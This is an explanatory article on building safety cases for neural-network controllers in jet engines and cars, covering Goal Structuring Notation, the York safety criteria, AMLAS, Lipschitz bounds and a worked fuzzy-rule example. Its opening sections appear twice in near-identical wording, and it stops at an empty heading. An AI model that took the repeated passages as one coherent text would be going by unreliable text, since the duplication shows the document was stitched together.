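# Safety arguments for neural network controllers: function mapping, input coverage, and derivatives and discontinuities

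## What a safety case for a learned controller has to show

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. In a jet engine, it reads shaft speeds, pressures and temperatures and sets the fuel flow. In a car with adaptive cruise control, it reads the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead and sets the acceleration. Engineers usually write the rule that connects measurements to commands by hand, as equations or a lookup table. In a learned controller, a training procedure fits the rule to data instead. The controllers considered here are neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. The engine or car that the controller acts on is called the plant.

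Training can produce a usable rule for a task where nobody knows how to write one down, but it is harder to get permission to use that rule where a bad command could hurt someone. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) reported that neural networks in safety-related work typically had only advisory roles, because the techniques then available did not give the assurance that certification requires. A safety case sets out that assurance.

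### The safety case and its notation

Kelly, Bate and colleagues, in *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, describe a safety case as a written argument, in one document or several, that people can use a system with acceptable safety in a particular context. A regulator must typically see an acceptable safety case before a safety-critical system enters service. Safety need only be acceptable because no engine is free of risk, and the context matters because an argument about a car on dry motorways does not cover the same car on snow.

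Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram, which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineers' body, publishes the current rules as SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The main symbols are these:

- A goal (a rectangle) is a claim, for example that a system can tolerate the failure of any single component.
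- A strategy (a parallelogram) explains how a set of smaller goals supports a larger one.
- A context (a box with rounded ends) fixes the scope of a claim or the meaning of a word in it.
- A solution (a circle) points to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.

Ovals mark assumptions, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a small hollow diamond marks a claim that still needs its argument. A reader starts at the top goal and follows the solid arrowheads down, checking at each step whether the lower claims together would be enough to support the one above.

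Kelly and colleagues give a worked example for a jet-engine controller made of several linked computers. One goal is to show that the controller's timing is correct. In a context box, they define "correct" as the engine operating within specified performance and environmental conditions. They split the goal into two claims, that the timing requirements are the right ones and that the system meets them. They support the first with more than ten million hours of safe operation on similar engines, simulation and engine trials, and the second with a predictable scheduling method and a mathematical analysis of the timing. The same split applies to a learned controller, since a network can fully meet a requirement that is itself wrong.

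An argument of this form can fail because a lower claim is false, or because the lower claims are all true but not enough to establish the claim above. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not show that it is true. With learned controllers, I expect much of the trouble to come from claims that are true but insufficient. For example, "the network passed 100,000 tests" can be true without establishing that "the network is safe at every input".

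## What a safety case for a learned controller has to show

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A jet engine's controller reads shaft speeds, pressures and temperatures and sets the fuel flow. An adaptive cruise controller reads the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead and sets the acceleration. Engineers usually write the rule that connects measurements to commands by hand, as equations or a lookup table. In a learned controller, a training procedure fits the rule to data. The learned controllers considered here are neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. The engine or car that the controller acts on is called the plant.

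Training can produce a usable rule when nobody knows how to write one down, but it is harder to get permission to use that rule where a bad command could hurt someone. Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, reported that neural networks in safety-related work typically had only advisory roles, because many of the available techniques did not give the assurance that certification requires. Engineers present that assurance in a safety case.

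### The safety case and its notation

*Building a Preliminary Safety Case* (Kelly, Bate and colleagues) describes a safety case as a document or set of documents arguing that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. A regulator must typically see an acceptable safety case before a safety-critical system enters service. The standard is acceptable safety because no engine is free of risk. The argument applies only to the given context, so an argument about a car on dry motorways does not cover the same car on snow.

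Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021); SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a company registered in England. The main symbols are these:

- A goal (a rectangle) is a claim, for example that a system can tolerate the failure of any single component.
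- A strategy (a parallelogram) explains how a set of smaller goals supports a larger one.
- A context (a rounded box) fixes the scope of a claim or the meaning of a word in it.
- A solution (a circle) points to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.

Ovals mark assumptions, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a small hollow diamond marks a claim that still lacks an argument. A reader starts at the top goal and follows the solid arrowheads down, checking at each step whether the lower claims together would be enough to support the one above.

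Kelly and colleagues work through an example for a jet-engine controller made of several linked computers. One of their goals is that the controller's timing is correct, which they define as the engine operating within defined performance and environmental conditions. They split this goal into a claim that the timing requirements are the right ones and a claim that the system meets them. They support the first claim with more than ten million hours of safe operation on similar engines, simulation and engine trials, and the second with a predictable scheduling method and a static analysis of the timing. The same split applies to a learned controller, since a network can fully meet a requirement that is itself wrong.

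An argument of this form fails if one of the lower claims is false, or if they are all true but together don't establish the claim above. No diagram can prevent the second failure, and SCSC warns that the use of GSN does not itself establish the truth of an argument. The second failure is the bigger worry for learned controllers, because a network can pass 100,000 tests without being safe at every input.

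### From a hazard to a requirement

A hazard is a system state that could lead to harm. One hazard in a jet engine is surge, in which violent pulsations of the airflow can cut thrust or destroy the engine. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, describe how engineers guard against surge. They plot a "surge line" across the range of engine speeds, then set a "working line" short of it to mark the limit of permitted operation. They then use safety analysis to derive limits on the individual controllers.

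The failure mode, the way a fault shows itself, comes between the hazard and the limit. Analysts look for failure modes by applying a list of guidewords to each function. The list in the Institution of Engineering and Technology's guide *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) includes "none", "too much", "too little", "too early", "too late" and "opposite". For a fuel command, "too much" means more fuel than the engine can burn without overheating. Overheating is a hazard, so the analysts require the fuel command to stay below a stated value at a given shaft speed and temperature.

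How strict the requirement has to be depends on the plant. Kelly and colleagues point out that a brief error in the fuel demand is unlikely to overheat an engine, because the metal takes time to warm up, but a persistent error could. A thrust reverser that deploys in flight can be catastrophic even if the fault is brief, and they cite the loss of a Lauda Air 767. Engineers therefore need to know about the plant, not just the network, to decide how large an error in a command is acceptable, how long it can last, and how fast the command can change.

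### The controller as a function

Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network is a mathematical function, f. It takes a list of measurements, x, and returns a command, f(x), and the same x always gives the same command. Designers can include earlier measurements in x if they want the controller to respond to the recent past. If the network keeps learning in service, f changes, and evidence about the old f may no longer hold. IET notes that conventional safety standards require an impact assessment and fresh verification of any such change before the system returns to use.

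The target function is the mapping that the network is meant to compute. Sometimes it exists in full, for instance as a large table that the network is to replace. Often engineers know it only through examples, so the training and test sets have to represent it with a limited number of samples. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) lists this as one of several difficulties.

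Testing has the same limit. If a controller has six inputs and a tester tries 100 values of each, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations, which would take about 32 years to run at a thousand tests a second. Even then, the tests would miss all the values in between. Tests of conventional software leave gaps too, but an engineer can often read the code and see that one simple formula handles every value from 10 to 20. Engineers can't read the weights of a typical network that way, and a network that is right at 10 and 20 may be badly wrong at 15.

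Regulators also expect very low failure rates. IET gives a range of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour for safety functions in continuous use, depending on how critical the function is. The strictest rate is equivalent to one failure in about 114,000 years of running a single machine. IET considers it unlikely that testing alone could demonstrate rates in this range for an AI system.

A safety case also has to address inputs beyond the samples. IET distinguishes four sets of inputs: those the software can accept, those it should expect in normal operation, those that arrive when something else in the system has failed, and those an attacker has chosen. For example, a broken temperature sensor might read zero on a hot engine. Because the network is a formula, it still returns a command for that reading, and the command itself doesn't show that the training data contained no such case.

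### Three claims about one function

The input domain is the set of inputs for which the safety case claims safe behaviour. With that in place, the case for a learned controller comes down to three claims about f:

- The mapping argument claims that the command is acceptable for each input considered. It is there to exclude a wrong command, such as too much fuel at low shaft speed.
- The coverage argument claims that the rules, tests or proofs behind the case reach the whole input domain, and that the system detects inputs outside the domain and handles them safely. It is there to exclude an input about which nobody has any evidence.
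- The continuity argument claims that the command neither jumps nor changes faster than the plant tolerates.

None of these follows from the others. A controller that always commands zero fuel is perfectly smooth but useless. Suppose instead that any fuel setting between 40 and 60 is acceptable at some operating point, and that the network commands 41 for one reading and 59 for an almost identical one. Both commands are acceptable, so the network could pass a check of its mapping even if the check covered every input. But ordinary sensor noise would flip the command between 41 and 59 many times a second, which could wear out a valve or shake the engine.

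One of these arguments can support another. If the output cannot change quickly as the input changes, a correct result at a tested input also limits how wrong the network can be at nearby inputs. A theorem states this limit precisely.

The three claims concern only the controller's function, f. Sensors, computer hardware, timing and human operators need separate arguments. Even if f is faultless, a vehicle is unsafe if its brakes respond too late. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a whole-system approach for this kind of reason.

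### Continuity, slope and the Lipschitz constant

Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, call a program continuous if arbitrarily small changes to its inputs cause only arbitrarily small changes to its outputs. More exactly, f is continuous at x if, for any output tolerance, however tight, all inputs close enough to x give outputs within that tolerance of f(x). A function that gives 41 below some threshold and 59 above it is discontinuous at the threshold, because no distance from the threshold is small enough to keep the output within, say, 1 unit of its value there.

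The derivative of f at x is the slope of f there, which is the change in output divided by the change in input, in the limit as the change in input shrinks to zero. If f has several inputs, it has a slope for each one, taken while the others stay fixed. At a kink, the function is continuous but its slope differs on the two sides, so it has no single derivative. For example, the function that returns the larger of zero and its input has a kink at zero, where the slope changes from 0 to 1. Many networks, called ReLU networks, consist of units that apply this function to a weighted sum of their inputs. The function of such a network is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, so it cannot jump. The software around the network can still introduce jumps, for instance by switching from one network to another at a set altitude.

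So for a ReLU network continuity comes free, and it is worth less than it sounds. A function that climbs from 0 to 100 while its input moves by 0.001 is continuous, and to a fuel valve it might as well be a jump. The safety case needs a number for the steepness, and the usual one is the Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y),

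where d(x, y) is the distance between them. The steep function just described needs an L of at least 100,000. A function with a jump has no finite L at all. For a continuous function of one input with separate kinks, L can be the largest slope, ignoring sign, on any of its pieces, so kinks do no harm. The value depends on the units and on how one measures distance, which takes some care when one input is a temperature and another a shaft speed: a single L that mixes them means little until someone has scaled them sensibly.

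### Change with input and change in time

A slope tells how the command changes when the input changes. An engine or a car responds to how the command changes from one moment to the next. For a fixed, smooth function of one input the two are connected by a simple rule:

rate of change of output = slope × rate of change of input.

If the slope is 0.4 and the input changes by 10 units a second, the output changes by 4 units a second. With several inputs, the contributions add up. A second input with slope 2, changing by 3 units a second, would contribute another 6, for a total of 10.

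A bound on the network's slope limits how fast its output can change only if there is also a bound on how fast its inputs can change. Physics often provides that second bound, since a heavy engine shaft, for example, cannot change speed instantly. But the reading from a faulty sensor can jump. If a reading drops by 50 units between one controller cycle and the next, a network with a slope of 0.4 changes its command by 20 units in that cycle, even though it still satisfies its slope bound. The continuity argument therefore depends on what the coverage argument has established about faulty inputs.

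The function can also change. Kurd and colleagues consider a system that redefines a controller's safety limits while the engine is running, and they warn that the switch could produce a spike in the output or a high derivative. Bounds on the slopes of the old and new functions would not rule that out, because the two functions may give different commands for the same input.

Engineers can also rate-limit the command after the controller has computed it. In the engine that Kurd and colleagues describe, the thrust and fuel demand is rate-limited to prevent over-acceleration. The limiter works whatever the network's slope, but while it is active, the plant receives a command that lags behind f(x). A mapping argument that covers only f(x) therefore doesn't describe the command the plant receives during that time.

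### Kinds of evidence

Evidence for the three claims can be product evidence, which is about the network itself, or process evidence, which is about how the team developed it. Product evidence includes test results, rules extracted from the network's weights, and a proven bound on its output. Process evidence covers how the team collected the data, whether the test data were independent of the training data, and which development standard the programmers followed. Kurd and Kelly put product evidence first because a team can follow every prescribed step and still produce a function that gives the wrong command at some input.

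Process evidence is still useful. Kelly and colleagues rely on it in their engine argument for design errors, which, unlike worn-out parts, have no easily measured failure rate. They support the claim that such errors are sufficiently unlikely by developing the system to Level A of the aviation software standard DO-178B. For a learned controller, process evidence can show that the network in the aircraft has the same weights as the one the testers examined. Without that, the product evidence might be about a different function.

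A network can be examined by black-box or white-box analysis. Black-box analysis uses only inputs and outputs. The analyst feeds in measurements and looks at the commands, perhaps varying one input at a time to see which ones matter. White-box analysis uses the network's internal structure, down to single units and weights. Kurd and Kelly hold that black-box analysis is not enough to show that a network computes the right function. Black-box tests can reveal a wrong command or a jump, but on their own they cannot rule one out between the tested points.

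Kurd and Kelly wanted white-box analysis to go beyond access to the weights and give each part of the network a meaning that an engineer could check. They complained that typical networks scatter their behaviour incomprehensibly across the weights. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually produced by software, that a property holds for every input in a stated set. It can use every weight in a network to establish that the output stays below a limit, even if nobody can say what any single weight is for. For a limit on fuel flow, that may be all the safety case needs. Verification helps less when the target function exists only as examples, because a proof needs a stated property.

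## The York safety argument for neural networks, and later patterns

Evidence about a network is only useful if it supports a claim that matters for safety. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly set out a list of such claims as a GSN diagram, intending it to apply to most types of neural network. Their top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical context. They support it with four criteria:

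- G2: the network's input-output function is "correctly mapped", meaning that it matches the target function.
- G3: the network's observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable.
- G4: the network tolerates faults in its inputs.
- G5: the network does not create hazardous outputs.

Seven context boxes clarify what these claims mean. C1 names the type of network. C2 covers the reason for using a network, which should be that it offers advantages conventional software can't. C3 defines "acceptably safe" as satisfying the criteria. C4 allows the function to match the target partly or completely, and C5 includes both known and unknown inputs. C6 defines an input fault as an input outside the specified set. C7 defines a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or outside the target function.

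C3 defines "acceptably safe" as meeting G2 to G5, so G1 follows from those four goals by definition. Whether they are the right four goals remains open. Kurd and Kelly also gave no detailed supporting arguments for any of them, so their diagram is an outline of a safety case.

G3 is mostly about learning in service. A network that keeps training can lose something it once had right, so G3 requires valid outputs to stay valid as learning continues. The weights may change as long as the outputs remain acceptable. If the developers freeze the weights before release, most of G3 holds automatically. Kurd and Kelly say this makes the safety argument easier but may reduce performance. They call G4 optional because the need for it depends on the application.

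### From "correctly" to "safely" mapped

In *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, Kurd, Kelly and Austin kept the diagram but changed G2 from "correctly mapped" to "safely mapped". "Safely" means that the developers have controlled the hazards the mapping could cause. Under the old wording, a fuel command slightly below the target value counted as an error even if it did no harm.

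Neural networks are most attractive when developers can't write down the whole target function, but this is also when the old wording was hardest to satisfy. Without the whole function, developers can't fully check that the network is correct, though they may still be able to say which commands are dangerous in which conditions.

This is why a partial function can be certifiable. Suppose an engine controller should handle climb, cruise and descent, but the team can only show that the network behaves as intended in climb and cruise. If the team has found and controlled every hazard in that partial function, Kurd, Kelly and Austin would allow certification on a basis they call "partial-but-safe".

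However, the network in the example would still issue fuel commands during descent, so the team must either switch to another controller for that phase or show that any command the network issues is harmless. If the mapping claim is weaker, the team must show more in the coverage argument. Switching the network off can also be unsafe. A car can often slow down and stop when its controller disengages, but an engine that loses its fuel command at take-off creates a new hazard.

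### Faults and failure modes

Kurd, Kelly and Austin defend the criteria by listing what can go wrong and assigning each problem to a criterion. They distinguish faults, which are defects in the network or its inputs, from failure modes, which are the ways those defects appear.

The faults under G2 are wrong parameter values, a structure that cannot learn the desired function, units that activate when they should not or fail to activate when they should, and missing or misplaced connections. These faults have two failure modes. Either the output for some valid input is undesired and could lead to a hazard, or the output is discontinuous over a series of inputs, which could cause hazardous fluctuations.

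Under G3, learning can turn a safe output into a hazardous one. It can also add units until the memory overflows, slow the network's response beyond an acceptable limit, or fail to finish in the time available. The fault under G4 is an input outside the valid region. G5 covers any fault, whatever its cause. The failure modes for both G4 and G5 are an output that is hazardous, missing or outside a safe region.

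The G2 faults are hard to apply to an ordinary network. Training can often produce nearly the same function with very different weights, so there is usually no correct value to judge a single weight against. An engineer can call a weight wrong only because the output is wrong. The G2 faults make more sense for a network whose parameters have meanings. The authors recommend a network of this kind, which they call "hybrid" because it represents if-then rules.

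Experts first write down the rules they know, and an algorithm converts these rules into a network. Training then refines the rules and adds new ones. Between rounds of training, another algorithm extracts the rules so that analysts can read them. The analysts rewrite any rule that could lead to a hazard and assemble new training data where knowledge is missing. After that, further learning may adjust the rules only within fixed bounds. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) applies this approach to a constrained fuzzy network.

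The reliability of the analysis depends on how accurately the extracted rules represent the network. If they only approximate it, the analysts have examined a different function from the one that will control the engine.

### Mapping, coverage and continuity in the York criteria

Kurd and his co-authors group their criteria as G2 to G5, with continuity appearing only as a failure mode under G2. The table regroups their material into mapping, coverage and continuity arguments. The sub-claims are a paraphrase, but the kinds of evidence are ones they propose.

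| Argument | Sub-claim | Place in the York work | Evidence the authors would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Analysts have identified the outputs that could lead to a hazard | G2 | Hazard analysis of the rules |
| Mapping | No valid input produces such an output | G2 and G5 | Rules extracted from the network's structure; bounds on the output |
| Mapping | Learning in service does not make a safe output hazardous | G3 | Limits on learning, taken from the hazard analysis |
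| Coverage | The rules leave no dangerous gap in the input domain | Hazard analysis of the rules | Review of the extracted rules between training rounds, with new data for any gaps |
| Coverage | The system detects inputs outside the domain and suppresses them | G4 | A gating network, which receives data only from a validated region |
| Coverage | A bad input that escapes detection still gives a safe output | G5 | An output monitor or output bounds |
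| Continuity | The output does not jump over a series of inputs | Failure mode under G2 | Hazard analysis of the rules |
| Continuity | The output does not change faster than the plant tolerates | Added in 2009 by Kurd and colleagues | Smoothing functions and limits on the rate of change |

Continuity has the weakest support. Kurd, Kelly and Austin state that hazard analysis can identify and prevent a discontinuous output, but give no calculation for finding one. The speed of change does not appear until the 2009 work on engines, which is concerned with hardware damage, for example from a nozzle that opens too fast.

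### Why black-box tests were not enough

Kurd and Kelly had seen good test results that added little to a safety case. Other researchers had improved performance on test sets by combining several networks, each developed in a different way for the same task, but nobody could determine what function each network computed.

A test set typically gives a single overall error. An average error of 0.1% might be harmless if it comes from tiny deviations everywhere, but disastrous if it comes from one flight condition in which the network is always badly wrong. Even when a test exposes a wrong output, it doesn't show which part of the network produced it, which makes hazards hard to identify and control. Kurd and Kelly also followed Defence Standard 00-55, a British military standard for safety-related software, in distinguishing arguments based on analysis from those based on testing. They expected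 a highly critical application to need both.

Part of this objection is now weaker because formal verification of some trained networks, including ones for aircraft collision avoidance, covers all the inputs between test points, where testing could miss a cluster of errors.

The authors reject black-box evidence as sufficient for G2, but in 2007 they accepted that black-box approaches might support G5, since an output monitor can work without knowledge of the network's internals.

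### Weaknesses in the structure

G2 and G5 overlap heavily. In the 2003 version, C7 counts an output outside the target function as hazardous, so for valid inputs G5 comes close to repeating G2. The overlap is clearer in the 2007 wording, because if no input can produce a hazardous output, then no valid input can. G2 still adds the failure mode of discontinuity and requires an account of how the network produces its outputs. Using both white-box analysis and an output monitor can be useful because one may catch what the other misses, but both provide evidence for largely the same claim.

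An output monitor may also give less protection than it appears to. A fixed ceiling on fuel flow has to allow enough fuel for take-off, but a command just under that ceiling could be dangerous at low shaft speed. A better monitor would vary the ceiling with shaft speed, temperature and other measurements. However, Kurd and colleagues report that such low-level bounds are impractical for safety engineers to determine when a controller has several inputs.

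Listing failure modes doesn't show that the list is complete. The 2007 list summarizes a longer one and allows for further criteria when a particular type of network brings new faults. Even so, the summary has gaps. It covers a response time that becomes too long through learning, but not a frozen network that was too slow from the start. It also omits an output that is continuous but far too steep, although it includes a discontinuous one.

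A more serious gap in the 2003 criteria is that the target function may itself be wrong. A network that reproduces a dangerous target satisfies G2. It may also satisfy G5, because C7 defines a hazardous output relative to that same target or to a specified set. The change to "safely mapped" helps because it directs analysts to look for hazards as well as departures from the target.

A stronger case for completeness would start from a division that covers every case. An input is either inside or outside the domain, its output is either acceptable or unacceptable, and the change from one output to the next is either tolerable or intolerable. The three arguments follow this division, so at the top level there is no fourth possibility for the function itself. However, the division doesn't identify which outputs are unacceptable, and an overlooked hazard would defeat it just as it would defeat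 a list.

The York criteria also lack numerical acceptance limits. The 2007 paper uses a symbol, τ, for the largest acceptable change in response time but gives it no value, and the other criteria don't have a symbol. A limit matters a great deal for continuity because a digital controller issues separate commands, perhaps 50 a second, so its output always moves in steps. Someone has to decide how large a step counts as a jump. Without that number, two assessors could look at the same recording and reach opposite conclusions.

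A team also cannot always use one fixed limit, because the right limit can depend on the situation. Kurd and colleagues describe an engine whose target surge margin, the distance it keeps from surge, is 6.6% in normal operation. The target falls to 1% during an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision, because a greater risk of surge is then preferable to a crash.

### A contract in place of a target function

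Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, give the argument a mathematical form. They start from the strictest claim, that for every input i in the input domain I, the trained model M gives the same result as the specification S:

M(i) = S(i).

For a task such as recognising pedestrians, nobody can write S in full. They therefore replace equality with a contract, which consists of assumptions A about the input and guarantees G about the result:

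for every i in I that satisfies A(i), G(i, M(i)) holds.

This is close to the York change from "correctly" to "safely" mapped. The model has to meet its guarantees only where the assumptions hold, rather than match a complete specification. Burton and colleagues then relax the claim further by requiring only that the probability of meeting the contract, over inputs that satisfy the assumptions, exceed a stated level, so the safety case can include a numerical target.

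The evidence is usually a score on a sample of inputs, and a high score supports the claim only if it implies a high enough probability over the whole domain. Burton and colleagues therefore ask for separate arguments that the sample is representative, that it can expose the relevant faults, and that results on it extend to inputs outside it. These are among six points that need their own justification, including the assumptions about the environment, the performance requirements, and the training process and data.

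They illustrate the weakness of test scores with a network trained to find pedestrians in street photographs. Using 383 test images, they looked for internal features that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. One of these features was active in about 85% of cases when the lower half was visible and in 5% when they masked it. A count of missed pedestrians and false alarms would not have revealed this dependence. But the experiment doesn't establish how often the network misses people whose legs are hidden, because it may still detect a pedestrian when the feature is inactive. The result supports Kurd and Kelly's case for looking inside the network, but only for finding out what to test next.

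The contract has two limitations for a controller. First, a high probability over the whole domain can mask a small region where the controller always fails. A controller that satisfies its contract for 99.9% of inputs might violate it on every icy road, if icy roads make up 0.1% of the inputs. Second, the guarantee as written covers only one input and its output, so a controller that jumps between two acceptable commands can satisfy it. To rule out such jumps, the team needs a guarantee about pairs of inputs, such as a Lipschitz bound, or it must include the previous command in the input so that G can limit the change from one command to the next.

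### Dividing the argument by stage of development

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), also from the University of York, follows the order in which a team builds a system. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment, and each has its own argument pattern. The top claim is that, in a defined environment, the component satisfies the safety requirements that engineers have allocated to it.

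AMLAS explicitly includes a claim that the York criteria of 2003 lacked. Before showing that the network meets its requirements, the team must show, through expert review or simulation, that those requirements are a valid development of the requirements for the whole system. A network that perfectly meets a bad requirement would fail at this step if the reviewers notice the problem.

Hawkins and colleagues always call for requirements of two kinds. Performance requirements are quantitative, such as locating a feature within five pixels of its true position. Robustness requirements concern inputs that differ from the training data but resemble them, including those from a flooded road or a failing sensor. In terms of the three arguments, the performance requirements belong mainly to mapping. Coverage is spread over several stages:

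- The robustness requirements list the ways in which inputs can vary, such as lighting.
- The data requirements state how fully the data must represent that variation.
- In deployment, the system checks that its assumptions still hold. If a pedestrian detector is only for daylight, for example, the car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

AMLAS has no separate stage or requirement for continuity. This is understandable, because it focuses on networks trained before use, particularly classifiers, whose output has to switch from one category to another somewhere. A team building a controller could add a limit on the output's rate of change as a robustness requirement, but nothing in the pattern would prompt them to.

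AMLAS also allows testing alone where Kurd and Kelly would not. Each safety requirement needs at least one verification activity, which can be testing or formal verification, and the team must justify its choice. The verification must be sufficiently independent of development, and the developers must not see the verification data.

One of the AMLAS examples shows the risk of relying on tests. A network predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. Testers try evenly spaced values and find it safe at all but three separate points. The guidance suggests gathering more data around those points, which should show how far those failures extend. But if unsafe regions are small enough to appear as isolated points, others may lie entirely between tests that passed, and more data around the known failures won't find them. A bound on the network's slope would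 help, because it limits how much the prediction can change between tested points.

The numerical limits in AMLAS come from outside the argument for the network. Hawkins and colleagues treat acceptable risk targets as an input from the system safety process, and list the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of experts and users as possible sources. The argument for the network rests on the assumption that the resulting requirements are right, which the safety case for the whole system has to justify.

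### Dividing the argument by what makes a risk acceptable

A safety case can instead address acceptable risk at the top of the argument and split there into two claims. One is that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the developers have taken every safety measure whose benefit justifies its cost. The other is that the failure rate is below a fixed limit, perhaps one based on the record of human operators.

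Neither claim is enough on its own. A sign reader that misses one stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can build at reasonable cost and still be too dangerous to drive a car. Conversely, a team that has met its fixed limit might ignore a cheap change that would halve the remaining risk.

The two claims need different evidence. For the first, the team can record what it tried during training and analysis and show that further effort brought little improvement. For the second, it needs fresh test data and a stated level of statistical confidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 cases, and the team wants at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a network that fails more often than this. It then needs

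0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.0001,

which takes 9,206 tests without a single failure. For a limit of one in a million, the number rises to about 9.2 million. The calculation also assumes that test cases occur in the same proportions as cases in service, which is a matter for the coverage argument.

This division makes the acceptance limit hard to overlook, but it provides little information about the function. A team could satisfy both claims for single outputs without examining how quickly the output changes. A controller would still need the mapping, coverage and continuity arguments beneath those claims.

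### What functional-safety standards say

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety in electrical and electronic systems, grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. In 2007, Kurd, Kelly and Austin reported that the standard allowed neural networks in safety-critical systems only at SIL 1, and that it mentioned them as a possible "safety bag", an external monitor that keeps another system out of unsafe states. The York criteria instead suggest placing a monitor around the network.

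Guidance specific to AI came much later. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A learned fuel controller with a conventional limiter around it could involve the first two. The German standards bodies DIN and VDE have identical editions dated July 2025.

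Nemko, a certification company, points out that a technical report offers guidance and sets no requirements. A team can use TR 5469 to choose methods, but can't cite it as a set of mandatory rules that its controller has met. ISO and IEC have been preparing a three-part successor, TS 22440, with the same title. They registered the part on requirements as a project in May 2024 and planned a second part for guidance, with much the same scope as TR 5469. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

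Individual industries, including aviation, have their own guidance. For road vehicles, ISO (2024) published PAS 8800, which includes a clause on applying ISO 26262, the established car-safety standard, to AI systems.

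## A fuzzy neural controller for jet engines

The York criteria set out what a safe network has to achieve, but not what kind of network could achieve it. Kurd and Kelly proposed one kind, the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN), and later tried it on a model of a jet engine. They wanted the network to keep learning after certification, for example to compensate for wear, so the safety argument has to hold for the network's current function and every function it might learn later.

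### Rules inside a network

SCANN is a constrained version of an existing network, the fuzzy self-organising map. In an ordinary self-organising map, each unit stands for a typical input, and training moves the units towards the data. In the fuzzy version, each unit is an if-then rule, such as "if the shaft speed is medium, set the fuel demand to about 4". The conditions are fuzzy in that a speed can be partly medium and partly high. The rules for medium and high speeds then both apply to some degree, and the network blends their outputs.

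Each number in a fuzzy map is part of a rule, such as the rule's output or the range of speeds that counts as "medium", so someone who knows engines can judge whether the number is reasonable.

Kurd and Kelly derive safety requirements from hazard analysis and express them as constraints on the network. Kurd and colleagues describe these constraints as functional safety barriers, which allow an action only when certain preconditions are met. Once the network is in service, learning can adjust the rules only within these constraints. The readable rules support criterion G2, and the limits on learning support G3.

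Kurd and Kelly use the safety case ambitiously. They want a regulator to approve a family of functions in advance, so that the network can move among them in service without being verified again each time. The team must then show that every function in the family is acceptable, including those nobody has ever run.

### A three-rule example

This invented example, not one of Kurd and Kelly's designs, is a network with three rules and one input, x, between 0 and 10.

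- If x is near 0, the output is 2.
- If x is near 5, the output is 4.
- If x is near 10, the output is 3.

Each rule has a weight that depends on how near x is to the rule's centre, c. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance of 5:

w(x) = max(0, 1 − |x − c| / 5).

The network returns the weighted average of the three outputs:

f(x) = (2w₁ + 4w₂ + 3w₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

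At x = 2, the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the output is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. As x goes from 0 to 5, the output rises linearly from 2 to 4, with a slope of 0.4. From 5 to 10, it falls linearly from 4 to 3, with a slope of −0.2. The output is continuous at x = 5, but its slope changes abruptly there.

Now suppose that learning may change only the rules' outputs, each by up to 0.5 in either direction. The lowest output any rule can reach is then 1.5 and the highest is 4.5. The network's output is a weighted average of the rules' outputs, so it stays between 1.5 and 4.5 whatever the network learns. The function is steepest if learning lowers the output of the rule at 0 to 1.5 and raises that of the rule at 5 to 4.5. It then climbs 3 units over a distance of 5, so no slope can exceed 0.6.

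The limits on the rules also limit the output more tightly at each input. Learning doesn't change the weights, so the change in f(x) is a weighted average of the changes in the rules, none of which is more than 0.5. The output at x = 0 therefore can't exceed 2.5, even though the maximum for the whole range is 4.5. This rules out a command of 4 at x = 0, which a fixed output monitor set at 4.5 would miss.

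The calculation covers infinitely many functions, one for each combination of outputs that learning could reach. It doesn't show that any of them is safe, because the 0.5 has to come from the hazard analysis. If an output of 4.5 at x = 5 would overheat the engine, the network could overheat it while staying within every limit.

The slope limit also leaves out the moment when learning changes the function. At x = 5, a single update could move the output from 3.5 to 4.5 while the input stays the same. If the input moves from x to x′ during the update, the most the output can change is

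|f_new(x′) − f_old(x)| ≤ 0.6 · |x′ − x| + 1.

The 1 is the distance between a rule's lower and upper limits. If the developers also limit each update to 0.01 per rule, the 1 becomes 0.01. A learning controller therefore needs limits on both the total change in a rule and the change per update.

### Rules that are too narrow

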